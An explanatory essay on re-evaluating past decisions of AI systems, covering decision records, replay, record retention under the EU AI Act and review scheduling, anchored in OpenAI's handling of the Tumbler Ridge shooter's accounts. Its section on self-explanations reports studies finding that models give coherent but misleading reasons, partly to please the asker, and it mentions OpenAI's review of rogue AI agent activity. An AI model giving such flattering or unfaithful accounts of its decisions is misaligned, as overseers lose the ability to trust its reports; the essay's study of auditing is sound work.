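# Re-evaluating the past decisions of an AI system, on a schedule or when new information arrives

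## What it means to re-evaluate a past decision

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account for breaking the company's usage policy, and OpenAI banned the account without telling the police about its owner. WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the owner, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. After the police announced her name, OpenAI discovered that she had a second account.

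Organisations now let AI systems decide, or help decide, which accounts to restrict, which conversations a person should read, which insurance claims to pay, and what an agent (a system that carries out tasks independently with software tools) does next. Usually nobody looks at these decisions again. A retrospective review examines past decisions to find errors or to decide whether the decisions should still stand. It can start on a set date or in response to a trigger, which is an event or finding that starts a review outside the schedule. Two large reviews of 2026 had triggers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 old test runs after a disclosure by OpenAI. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI has been searching roughly 50 petabytes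 of data about its own models' activity.

It helps to specify which decision is being re-evaluated. The Tumbler Ridge case contains at least four. A machine flagged the account, people decided to ban it, people decided not to refer it to the police, and a system that looks for returning offenders later let a new account through. Someone could defend the ban and criticize the non-referral, so a review that asks whether OpenAI "got it right" in June 2025 will conflate separate decisions. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) defines automated decision-making broadly enough to cover all four, including both processes that produce a decision directly and processes that produce information on which a person then decides. Drawing on English administrative law, Cobbe, Lee and Singh treat a decision as a process that begins before the moment of choice and continues into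 its effects, and they want both the individual decision and the whole process to be open to review. They point out that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose someone used it for or in an assumption made when designing it.

### How it differs from monitoring, appeals and testing

Real-time monitoring checks decisions as the system makes them, while there is still time to stop one. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) formalizes this. An AI system proposes decisions one at a time over T rounds, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an auditor checks only some of them. The aim is to use as few checks as possible while keeping the fraction of errors that escape the audit at or below a chosen level α, up to a term that vanishes as T grows. The guarantee is useful, but for any α above zero it permits some errors to get through, and nothing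 in the archive distinguishes them from the other decisions. Monitoring is also limited to what the auditor knows at the time, so no auditor in June 2025 could have checked the ban against an account that OpenAI found eight months later.

Monitoring, where possible, is usually better than review because it can prevent harm that a review would only find afterwards. Anthropic concedes that, in its own case, real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

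An appeal starts with the person affected by a decision. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, users can appeal enforcement decisions, and the company reviews those appeals to confirm the outcome. People appeal only decisions that they know about and dislike, so appeals almost never reveal a mistaken decision not to report a user. The user has no reason to complain, and the people whom the user might hurt don't know that there was a decision. After the shooting, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked OpenAI to apply its new safety standards retroactively. By his account in BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. That meant reviewing previously flagged cases, which an appeal process would not have reached, to see whether any should go to the police.

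Re-testing runs the model on fresh cases and measures how often it is right. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects operators to plan these tests, including the sampling method and size, a target accuracy rate and an acceptable tolerance (*Human review*). A good test gives the current system's error rate, but it doesn't identify or provide a remedy for the people whom an earlier version wrongly restricted.

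When a model is tested against old decisions instead of fresh cases, counting agreement as success assumes that the old decisions were right, which is still in doubt. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to automate decisions about kidneys from deceased donors, measures its system's performance against historical decisions but warns against treating them as ground truth.

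### What a review can find

Most decisions will stand in a system that works reasonably well. When a decision doesn't stand, or when harm followed it, the reviewer chooses one of three findings.

A decision-time error is a decision that was wrong given decision-time information and the rule then in force. Decision-time information is what the system had when it decided, or could have obtained with the checks expected of it. The system can misjudge information it had, as when it restricts a user for a threat although the message on file plainly quotes a newspaper report of somebody else's threat. It can also fail to obtain information it should have had, as when it restricts an account for sending hundreds of identical messages in an hour and skips the required look-up, which would have shown that the sender was a registered charity running an appeal.

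These two errors need different repairs, a better classifier for the misread newspaper quotation and a working look-up for the charity's registration. They also need different methods of detection. Replay, running a model again on a stored case to see what it decides, may expose the misread quotation. It won't expose the missing look-up if the stored case contains only what the system saw, because the registration will be missing from the replay too.

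Whether a decision counts as a failure to look depends on which checks were expected of the system. After a disaster, anyone can think of one more check that would have caught the problem. Unless the operator wrote down the required checks beforehand, a reviewer can classify almost any unlucky decision as a failure to look.

A bad outcome is harm that followed a decision, whether or not the decision was an error. It counts as a separate finding when the harm is real and the decision was sound. A third possible finding is an outdated decision, which was right when the system made it but would be wrong today because facts or rules have changed. Suppose a bank reports a payment card as stolen, the system restricts the account that used it, and the bank withdraws the report a month later. The restriction was correct when the system imposed it but should now be lifted.

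A change to one rule can affect thousands of past decisions. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, a study of human decisions about donor kidneys, proposes that clinicians audit 113 rules extracted from the record rather than re-examine 21,574 organs one by one. Each rule then stays in use for now, goes back to people to decide organ by organ, or is marked for the opposite action because of new research or policy. In a hypothetical audit by a language-model agent, about 2,700 of some 20,000 kidneys fell under rules that the agent recommended for further review. One of those rules covered kidneys that doctors had tended to reject despite low, and therefore favorable, scores on an index of donor risk; recent research suggests that these rejections may no longer be justified. The paper says that more extensive clinical review is still needed, so the audit shows how a reviewer can look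 for outdated decisions but doesn't yet establish that these were outdated.

A decision can both be outdated and have a bad outcome, which is how OpenAI presents its decision not to refer the account. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon that, based on "what we could see at that time", OpenAI had not identified credible and imminent planning that met its threshold. The company has since loosened the criteria to allow for users who never mention a target, a means and a time in the chat. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the newer protocol.

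Some evidence counts against that reading. Employees took Van Rootselaar's descriptions of gun violence as a sign of possible real violence and argued for alerting the police, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. If they were right that the account met the threshold at the time, OpenAI misjudged information it had. But they may have thought the threshold itself was too high, which is a complaint about the rule. The same article describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which investigators pressed for far more referrals than the 15 to 30 or so that OpenAI made in a year, so at least part of the disagreement was about the rule. A reviewer would need the conversations and the exact wording of the threshold in June 2025 to settle the matter. OpenAI would also be much more comfortable with a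 finding of "outdated" than one of "error", since families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits, some of them alleging negligence.

I think most reviewers would judge the rule openly and separately from the decisions made under it. Otherwise an organisation could escape criticism by writing a careless rule and following it exactly, since it would never commit a decision-time error. A review can validly conclude that the system applied the rule correctly, but that the rule was bad and the people who wrote it are responsible. If the review called each decision under the rule an error, engineers would try to repair a model that did what its operator asked.

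The second account may involve the other kind of error. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who come back, and this user got past it. The second account can't count against the June ban, because it didn't exist yet, but it is relevant to the later decision to let that account operate. That decision was a decision-time error if the system skipped a check or ran it badly, which would be a failure to obtain information, but not if her disguise was good enough to beat any check one could reasonably expect.

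### Why the outcome does not settle the finding

Soundness and outcome vary independently, which gives four combinations. The table takes one type of decision, leaving an account alone.

| | No harm followed | Harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | The account shows no sign of abuse, and its owner never causes trouble. The decision stands. | The account shows no sign of abuse, and its owner later uses it for fraud. Bad outcome without error. |
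| **Unsound decision** | The account openly offers stolen card numbers, and no buyer turns up. Decision-time error, probably unnoticed. | The account openly offers stolen card numbers, and buyers use them. Decision-time error with a bad outcome. |

To judge whether a past decision was sound, a reviewer has to check the information the system had at the time and the rule it applied, because the outcome shows only how the decision turned out.

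Sound decisions will keep adding entries to the top right cell if a system makes enough of them. Suppose one in 1,000 accounts with a certain pattern of messages belongs to someone who goes on to do serious harm, and the rule is to leave such accounts alone for the sake of the other 999. If the system follows the rule for 5,000 of these accounts, harm will follow in about five cases. Those outcomes are bad, but the decisions that preceded them were not errors. Anyone arguing for a stricter rule also has to consider the harm it would cause. According to Mint, OpenAI's stated worry was the distress to a young person and their family when the police arrive unannounced.

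Reviews tend to neglect the bottom left cell, and a case in Texas may be a real example. OpenAI staff also debated what to do about a teenager there who had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school for hours, and who uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of the building. The company's leaders decided not to contact the police. He has committed no violence so far that the employees know of. As described, the Texas record looks, if anything, more alarming than the one from British Columbia, yet a reviewer who judged by results would approve the Texas decision and condemn the other.

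Results are a poor guide for other reasons too. "So far" means that an entry can still move from the left column to the right. Reviewers who know how things ended are also prone to hindsight bias, where the outcome seems more foreseeable than it was, and outcome bias, where they rate the same decision lower because it turned out badly. And often there is no outcome to look up, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. This is known as the problem of selective labels. For example, if an account was banned, reviewers can't see what it would have done had it stayed active.

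### An example with numbers

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. An abuse-detection system handles 100,000 accounts in one quarter. It flags 2,000 for restriction and leaves 98,000 alone. Of the flags, 200 (10%) are wrong. The system should also have flagged 490 (0.5%) of the accounts it left alone. "Wrong" here means a decision-time error.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
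| **Flagged** | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| **Left alone** | 97,510 | 490 | 98,000 |
| **All accounts** | 99,310 | 690 | 100,000 |

The reviewers can see the 2,000 and the 98,000, but not the figures in the two middle columns, which they want to find out.

The full table shows that the system is right 99.3% of the time, but it flagged only 1,800 of the 2,290 accounts that deserved a flag, missing more than a fifth of the abuse. A reviewer who picks records at random will find an error in about one in ten flags and one in 200 accounts left alone. Even so, 71% of all the errors (490 of 690) are among the accounts left alone, because that group is much larger. Appeals won't reveal those 490 errors. Even if every wrongly flagged user appealed and won, the operator would learn only of the other 200.

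The reversal rate, the share of re-examined decisions that reviewers overturn, therefore depends heavily on which decisions they re-examine. For the same system, reviewers who never made a mistake would overturn 10% of the flags, 0.5% of the decisions to leave accounts alone, or 0.69% of all decisions. If the operator tightened its rule in the next quarter, some of the 97,510 correct decisions to leave accounts alone would become outdated, but the number of errors would stay at 690.

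A review of that quarter would go roughly like this. The operator has kept a decision record for each account, listing the inputs, the model and rule versions, the output, the action taken and any human involvement. A date or a trigger starts the review. Reviewers choose which records to read, often using a screen, an automated first pass that selects some for closer reading. They judge each decision by the information available and the rule in force when it was made, ask separately whether they would make the same decision today, and log the finding with their reasons. The operator then makes any corrections needed. It also needs a way to re-examine the reviewers' work, which the ICO recommends in case a reviewer has acted improperly.

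## Recording decisions so that they can be reconstructed

Reviewers can judge a decision by the information the system had at the time only if someone stored that information. Cobbe and colleagues set out this requirement in 2021 under the name reviewability, building on their earlier work on decisions by public bodies. They split an automated decision process into four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them. At each stage, the operator works out who may later have to account to whom, and records the information that account would require. The approach is based on how courts review officials' decisions. A court generally asks whether the official considered the right information and followed a proper process, not whether it agrees with the result. Reviewers can ask the same questions about software without understanding how the model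 works internally.

Cobbe and colleagues insist that operators record what actually happens, because daily practice tends to depart from manuals and specifications. In the case of the charity whose account a system restricted after skipping a required look-up, a file listing the required checks would suggest that the look-up had run. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that an incomplete record can lead reviewers to the wrong fault. If the operator stored the charity's messages and the verdict but nothing about the look-up, a reviewer would probably blame the classifier.

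### What the record should hold

For the abuse-detection system in the invented example, a usable decision record would have eleven parts.

| Item | What a reviewer can settle with it |
|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Whether the messages supported the decision, even if the user has since edited or deleted them |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the system worked from the right passages, in the version then current |
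| Tool results | Whether each required check ran, and what came back |
| Memory | Whether notes from earlier cases influenced this one |
| Prompt | Which instructions the model had |
| Model version and settings | Which other decisions came from the same model, and whether a replay uses it |
| Score | How close the case was to the line |
| Threshold | Whether the action followed from the score |
| Policy version | Whether the decision was right under the rule then in force |
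| Action and time | What happened to the account, and what may need undoing |
| Human involvement | Who decided, what they saw and what power they had to decide otherwise |

Some recorded details are useful only in combination. Suppose the system restricted an account in March with a score of 0.83, when the threshold was 0.80, and the operator raised the threshold to 0.85 in May. A reviewer who has the score but only the current threshold will conclude that the system malfunctioned, because 0.83 is below 0.85.

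A language model's input usually includes more than the user's message. Before each call to the model, the surrounding software combines instructions, retrieved passages, tool descriptions and saved notes into one long text. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool for auditing agents that logs this whole text for each call, so that researchers don't have to infer from the final output what information the agent had.

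It is easy to record a model's interpretation of a tool result instead of the result itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates observations, such as a tool's response or exit status, from interpretations, such as a model's statement of what the response means. Suppose the charity look-up times out and the model writes "no registration found". If the operator keeps only that sentence, a reviewer will think the look-up finished and found nothing.

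The name of a model may not identify it either, since a provider can change the model behind the name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* therefore logs both the name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported. Even both names may not be enough. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) records calls to six commercial systems on September 1, 2026. One call requested "mistral-large-latest" and the provider reported the same name, so no one can later tell from the names which model was the latest that day. The paper also lists the providers' default sampling settings as unknown because the providers don't disclose them. An operator can avoid some of these unknowns by choosing the settings itself. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) notes that the default temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the output, differs between providers and can change over time.

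Organisations document human involvement badly more often than any other part of a decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends instead naming the reviewer and recording that person's authority, what prompts them to step in and where they escalate a case. The most bitter dispute over Tumbler Ridge is about a choice people made, so a log of only the machine's flag would leave out most of what a later reviewer needs.

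In a small test of how much the extra fields help, *Brain API* (2026) tried to use the record alone to answer six questions that an auditor might ask about a past decision. On average, a full decision record contained the answers to all six, and an ordinary log of approvals and rejections contained the answers to two. The ordinary log omitted the alternatives that the system passed over, and it didn't contain enough information to reconstruct the choice. The paper re-derived all ten decisions it tested from the full records. However, the system's designers wrote the questions, and re-deriving a choice from stored rankings shows only that it followed from those rankings, which may have been wrong.

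Records also need protection from people with an interest in changing them. An operator facing lawsuits over its old decisions has an obvious reason to alter the records, and *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, does not count a log that anyone can edit as evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging, the organisations using the agent for protecting the logs against tampering, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents for keeping their separate logs consistent.

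The log format needs a version number too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that adding a field changes what anyone can infer from later entries. If the operator added a field for the charity look-up in February, a blank in March may mean that the look-up never ran, but a blank in January means only that the field didn't exist yet.

### When a fact was true and when the system learned it

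Every stored fact needs two dates. Valid time is when the fact was true, and transaction time is when the database stored it. *Transaction time models in multi-state life insurance* (2022) credits the distinction to Snodgrass and Ahn, who proposed it for databases in 1985. Insurers care about the distinction because they often hear of an illness or a death long after it happened. Designers of AI agents have recently applied it to agents' memories, as in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026).

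Suppose a thief steals a payment card on March 1 and uses it to pay for an account. The abuse-detection system examines the account on March 10 and takes no action. The operator receives the bank's report of the theft on March 20.

| Event | Date in the world | Date in the operator's database |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the card | March 1 | March 20 |
| Decision to leave the account alone | March 10 | March 10 |

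In June, a reviewer queries the database for facts about the account that were true on March 10. The results include the theft of the card, which happened on March 1 but had not been reported to the system by March 10. The reviewer wrongly concludes that the system ignored a stolen card and logs a decision-time error. The query should have selected only facts that were true on March 10 and already in the database that day, in which case it would have returned nothing about the card. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives code for such a query, which takes one date for the state of the world and another for the state of the agent's knowledge.

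That shows that the system didn't ignore a report, but it may still have failed to look for one. If the bank put the card on a shared register on March 5, and the operator's rules required the system to check that register, then leaving the account alone was an error. The reviewer can't detect this error from the operator's own two dates alone, and also needs the log of checks and the date the outside source first had the information.

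Corrections cause the opposite mistake. Say the system restricts the account on March 21 because of the bank's report, and the bank withdraws the report on April 20 after finding that nobody stole the card. If the operator overwrites the entry, a reviewer in June will find no recorded reason for the restriction. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) notes that a store with one date per fact can't distinguish a change in the world from a later correction of the record. It proposes closing the old entry, leaving it in place and adding a new one that points back to it. The reviewer can then see that the bank's report was on file on March 21 and that the bank withdrew it on April 20.

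*post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) describes software that builds a database of facts from documents and treats a fact with no stated period as true at all times. This is a sensible default, because most prose doesn't give dates. But if a reviewer looks for what was on file in March by searching only on valid time (the period when a fact was true), the results will include undated facts that the system first recorded in May. The software also stores when each fact was recorded, so the reviewer can exclude those facts.

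### Why running the case again may not reproduce the decision

Running the model again on a stored case is a faithful replay only if the model, its behaviour and its environment are the same as they were for the original decision. A reviewer with a complete record may still have none of these.

When a provider retires a model, operators who rented it can no longer run it. *NovaFabric* notes that providers also alter both the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and the routing of requests without notice, so a model still on offer may have changed. Running a successor on the stored case helps find outdated decisions, because it shows how the case would be decided today. But the result is poor evidence of what the old model would have done, and the newer model may have learned the outcome in training.

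The same model can also give different answers to the same input. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts with the temperature at zero, which should remove deliberate randomness. GPT-4o-mini still produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new output. Both models are old by now, and the figures overstate how often a decision would change, because two differently worded outputs can contain the same verdict. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) lists possible causes on the provider's side, including undocumented updates, changes that speed up the model, and spreading requests across many machines.

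Borderline decisions are probably the least repeatable. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens, which are short pieces of text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much those probabilities shift between identical runs. It found significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none for those near 0 or 1.

If a model restricts a certain account in 60% of runs, two independent runs will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If it restricts the account in 95% of runs, they will disagree 9.5% of the time. A single replay that contradicts the original decision is therefore weak evidence that the original was wrong. Twenty replays would give a rough idea of how firm the verdict was, and a thirteen-to-seven split would mainly show that the model had no settled answer.

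The surroundings of a decision are the hardest thing to restore. Many systems carry a memory from one case to the next, and it keeps growing after the decision under review. In *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of including later entries in a replay. They studied search systems that find the tables and passages needed for a request and re-rank the results using a memory of other requests. They arranged requests from three public data sets into sequences, stopped at 400 points in each sequence, and ran the same request with different memories. One memory held only earlier entries, while another could also draw on later ones. The documents, search method and memory size stayed the same between these runs. The experiment produced 216,000 rows of results across two search methods, two types of ordering, five random seeds and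 nine memory conditions.

Each request could use up to 32 memory slots, and later entries, when available, filled 50.1% to 54.0% of the slots on average. Recall, here the share of needed items that appeared in the top 100 results, was 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points higher than with a memory that held only earlier entries. Zhou and colleagues also ran a version in which they froze the documents at the historical date but built the memory from the full log, as a hurried reviewer would. The results were identical to those with unrestricted access to later information. The researchers expected this because they had designed the two conditions to match as a check on their software, but it does confirm that freezing the documents gives no protection if the memory stays open.

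Access to later entries could make a component look better than it was, whether it helped or harmed the search. The first type of memory tested made the search worse by 6.57 to 14.37 points compared with no memory, and later entries masked between a third and a half of that harm. A second type, which used simulated user feedback, improved the search, but later entries made the improvement look larger than it was. Contamination was heavier for older requests: later entries filled 77.5% of the slots a fifth of the way through a sequence, against 25.7% at four fifths. Retrospective reviews go back to old cases, so they are likely to have the heavier contamination. However, the experiment measured search quality on benchmark data and doesn't show how often a live decision to restrict an account would change.

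The fix is to rebuild the memory from a log that nobody overwrites, using only entries from before the decision. Each summary or profile gets the date of the latest event used to make it. If the abuse-detection system built a risk profile from a user's messages between January and May, a replay of a March decision can't use that profile, even if most of the messages are from February. A reviewer who can't get these dates from a provider can do only a partial audit.

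### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the model why it decided as it did takes much less work than any of this, but the model produces its explanation in a separate computation that starts from the answer already given. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), nothing guarantees that this second computation draws on whatever drove the first, so the model may construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. If the operator has since replaced the model, the new one took no part in the decision and has only the information in the file.

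*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models' stated reasons poorly matched their actual decision process. In its own test, changing the wording around a task changed models' reports about their internal state, but not the state itself, as measured by how the models functioned. Explanations that name a change that would have reversed the decision are also unreliable, according to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, a 2025 conference paper cited in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says that models may give coherent but misleading reasons because they tend to please the person asking.

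Models' explanations do carry information about how they decide. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had one set of models predict how another set would behave on related questions, with and without the second set's explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But the paper also found badly misleading explanations. In a driving dilemma, one model explained its choice, then acted against that explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation for the same question. So even though explanations help on average, the one a reviewer is examining may still be wrong.

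The Singapore Consensus recommends logging the reasoning a model writes while it is deciding. This is better than an explanation the model writes months later, because the eventual outcome can't have influenced it. But it is still the model's own account, and *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* reviews experiments, including some where hints slipped into a prompt biased such reasoning.

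A reviewer who has the stored inputs and a working copy of the model can test the model's explanation as well as ask for it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) changes one factor in the input and checks whether the explanation reflects the effect. Suppose the model's explanation for restricting an account is that it sent 400 identical messages. The reviewer deletes all but one of the messages and runs the case twenty times. If the model still restricts the account in nearly every run, the explanation was at best incomplete.

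### How long to keep the record

The reasons given so far favor storing more, but much of what the operator would store is other people's private messages. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could expose people if they leaked and could attract police and surveillance agencies. They also doubt that storing everything helps reviewers, who may be unable to find what matters.

In the text before this year's amendments, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 12*). It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which must log the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An operator could log all of these and still lack the prompt, the threshold and the policy version.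 Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*).

None of the three duties applies yet. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex moves the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit and policing. For AI in products that fall under EU safety law, the date is August 2, 2028. The duties don't apply to a system already on the market before its date unless its design later changes significantly. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline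 of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. An online service's abuse filter probably isn't high-risk, so the operator in the example would have to choose its own retention period.

Data-protection law can limit this record-keeping. Articles 19 and 26 both defer to it where it provides otherwise, and the Omnibus confirms that the AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) unaffected. The GDPR lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. A written review schedule, with a stated reason for keeping each field, justifies retention much better than the thought that someone might want to review the decision one day.

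Six months is a short time to keep records for re-evaluation. About eight months passed between OpenAI's ban of Van Rootselaar's account and the shooting. In the invented example, suppose the system made its 100,000 decisions evenly from January to March, and the operator deletes each record after six months. On August 31, an engineer discovers that the charity look-up had been timing out all quarter. Only the March records are left, about a third of the total. Reviewers can list every flag in those records with a failed look-up and check each sender against the register.

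The records for about 67,000 decisions from January and February are gone, including about 1,330 flags. On the example's figures, about 460 of the quarter's 690 errors were among those decisions. The operator can see which accounts are restricted today and decide those cases again. But it can't tell which restrictions followed a failed look-up, so it can't separate errors from decisions that have become outdated. It will also miss any charity that gave up and closed its account.

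Keeping different fields for different periods would avoid much of this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes policies that restrict, encrypt or permanently redact individual fields. The operator could delete the messages after six months and keep the dates, versions, score, threshold, action and look-up status for two years. In August its reviewers could find every January flag with a failed look-up and run the check again without reading anybody's messages. They couldn't tell whether the system had misread a quotation, because the quotation would have been deleted. The remaining fields are still personal data as long as the operator can link them to an account holder, so it has to justify keeping them for two years.

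## Setting a review schedule

Reviewers can only re-evaluate decisions whose records still exist, so the retention period sets the latest date for a review. Within that limit, an operator can schedule the review by the calendar, the severity of the decisions, the number of decisions, or how long outcomes take to become known.

### Four ways to set the date

A fixed calendar interval is the easiest schedule to staff and enforce, since anyone can see whether the March review took place. It also makes people check the system when nothing seems wrong. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), written for banks that rely on statistical models, argued that checks are important in good economic times because that is when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. It told banks to review each model at least once a year.

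A fixed review interval can be too short for the people doing the reviews. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs automated decisions by federal departments, took effect in April 2019 and at first had to be reviewed every six months. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on the team responsible, report in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that the amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finalize, by which time the government's use of AI had changed significantly. The team usually had one or two reviews underway, which left less time to help departments follow the directive. There was also little new evidence to review, because departments had published only five of the impact assessments that the directive requires.

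Consultations on the third review began in April 2022, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, when a strict six-month cycle would have been on its sixth. A year later the government extended the interval to two years and let its chief information officer request extra reviews (Government of Canada, *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2023). These were reviews of a rule, which require consultation and high-level approval, so they don't indicate how long it takes to re-read account restrictions. But in either case, if the interval is shorter than the time needed to finish a review and act on it, reviewers start again before anyone has made the last set of corrections.

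Reviewing decisions more often where errors would do more harm should catch the most serious errors sooner. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores a system on 65 questions about risk and assigns it one of four impact levels. It suggests departments may update the assessment more often at the top two levels, or when a system handles high volumes, affects many people or operates in a fast-changing environment.

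Someone has to grade severity in advance, usually from the action taken, and this can misdirect reviews. In the invented example, an operator might review restrictions every month and decisions to leave accounts alone once a year, because a restriction visibly hurts somebody. That would neglect the decisions to leave accounts alone, where most of the errors are. Frequent review also does little for decisions that nobody can reverse. The levels in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* run from effects that are often reversible and brief to effects that are often irreversible and perpetual. For the top two levels, the 2023 text requires a person to make the final decision, which protects people better than finding the error a week later.

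Reviewing after a fixed number of decisions makes reviews more frequent when the system makes more decisions. The abuse-detection system flags 2,000 accounts in a 90-day quarter, or about 22 a day, so a review after every 1,000 flags would come about every 45 days. If a faulty update tripled the number of flags, the review would come after 15 days. But if the update made the system miss most abuse, and flags fell to two a day, the next review would be 500 days away. Reviews of rare decisions would also be far apart, even when the system works properly. At OpenAI's earlier rate of 15 to 30 police referrals a year, 1,000 referrals would take more than three decades. A schedule based on a count therefore also needs a maximum number of days between reviews.

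The remaining option is to wait until outcomes are known. In its 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve told banks to back-test models, comparing their forecasts with actual outcomes, at a frequency that matches the forecast horizon. If a model predicts whether borrowers will default within a year, three months of repayments can't show whether it was right.

A review held too early can mislead. Suppose that all 490 accounts the system wrongly left alone eventually produce a fraud report, and that the reports arrive evenly over the 120 days after each decision. On the last day of the quarter, the average decision is 45 days old, so only about 184 of the 490 reports have arrived (45/120). The system seems to have missed abuse in 0.19% of the accounts it left alone, but the real figure is 0.5%. Reviewers would also know of about 102 misses from January and only 20 from March, because the March decisions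 are newer. They might well conclude that the system had improved fivefold, although its error rate never changed. Comparing decisions at the same age, here 120 days, prevents this mistake.

Waiting for outcomes also has drawbacks. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that the true answers may arrive late or never, and argues for continuous monitoring that estimates the risk of a violation under uncertainty. Reviewers can also find many decision-time errors without knowing the outcome. The failed charity look-up was visible in the record the day it happened, and waiting 120 days to review it would leave the charity restricted in the meantime. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a review six months after the ban would have come before the shooting and could have examined the decision not to refer the account.

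For the example, I expect a combination to work best. Reviewers could read files every month, or start early if the system makes 1,000 flags before the month ends (50% more than usual). They could also return to each month's decisions 120 days after the month ends to look for misses they can detect only from outcomes.

### How long the interval should be

A simple model gives a starting point for choosing the number of days. Let c be the cost of holding one review. Errors made since the last review go on doing harm until someone corrects them, so the harm per day grows by some amount, h, every day. Over an interval of T days it climbs from zero to hT, which averages hT/2. The review itself costs c/T a day when spread over the same interval. The average daily cost is therefore:

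c/T + hT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + h/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/h)

Inventory managers use a formula of the same form to decide how much stock to order at a time.

Suppose a review costs $20,000, and the system makes ten new errors a day, each costing $4 a day until someone corrects it. Then h is $40, and the best interval is √1,000, or about 32 days. (The 690 errors in the example quarter come to nearly eight a day, which would give an interval of 36 days.) The table compares 32 days with some alternatives. Its last column covers the case, discussed below, in which each review misses half the outstanding errors at random.

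| Days between reviews | Review cost per day | Harm per day | Total per day | Total if half are missed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $2,857 | $140 | $2,997 | $3,277 |
| 18 | $1,111 | $360 | $1,471 | $2,191 |
| 32 | $625 | $640 | $1,265 | $2,545 |
| 90 | $222 | $1,800 | $2,022 | $5,622 |

The operator doesn't need precise figures. Reviewing twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the total by only 25%, and because of the square root, the estimate of h must be wrong by a factor of four to change the interval that much. The square root also limits how much more often the operator should review when errors are more severe. If each error cost $400 a day instead of $4, a hundredfold increase, the operator should review ten times as often, about every three days.

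The cost c is easy to overestimate. Reading each record once costs the same in total whether reviewers do it monthly or quarterly, so c should exclude that expense. If reading accounts for $12,000 of the $20,000, c is only $8,000 and the best interval is 20 days. Automation can reduce c much further. At $200 a review, the best interval is about three days, and as c approaches zero, the interval shrinks toward the continuous auditing that Vadlamani and colleagues want, provided the cheaper review finds the same errors.

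The formula assumes that errors arrive steadily, that reviewers find all of them, and that correcting an error stops the harm. Errors don't arrive steadily when a bad software update produces thousands at once. Reviews scheduled around the average rate will catch these errors late, so operators also need reviews triggered by events. If an error does all its damage in the first hour, later correction can't reduce that damage, so it shouldn't count towards h.

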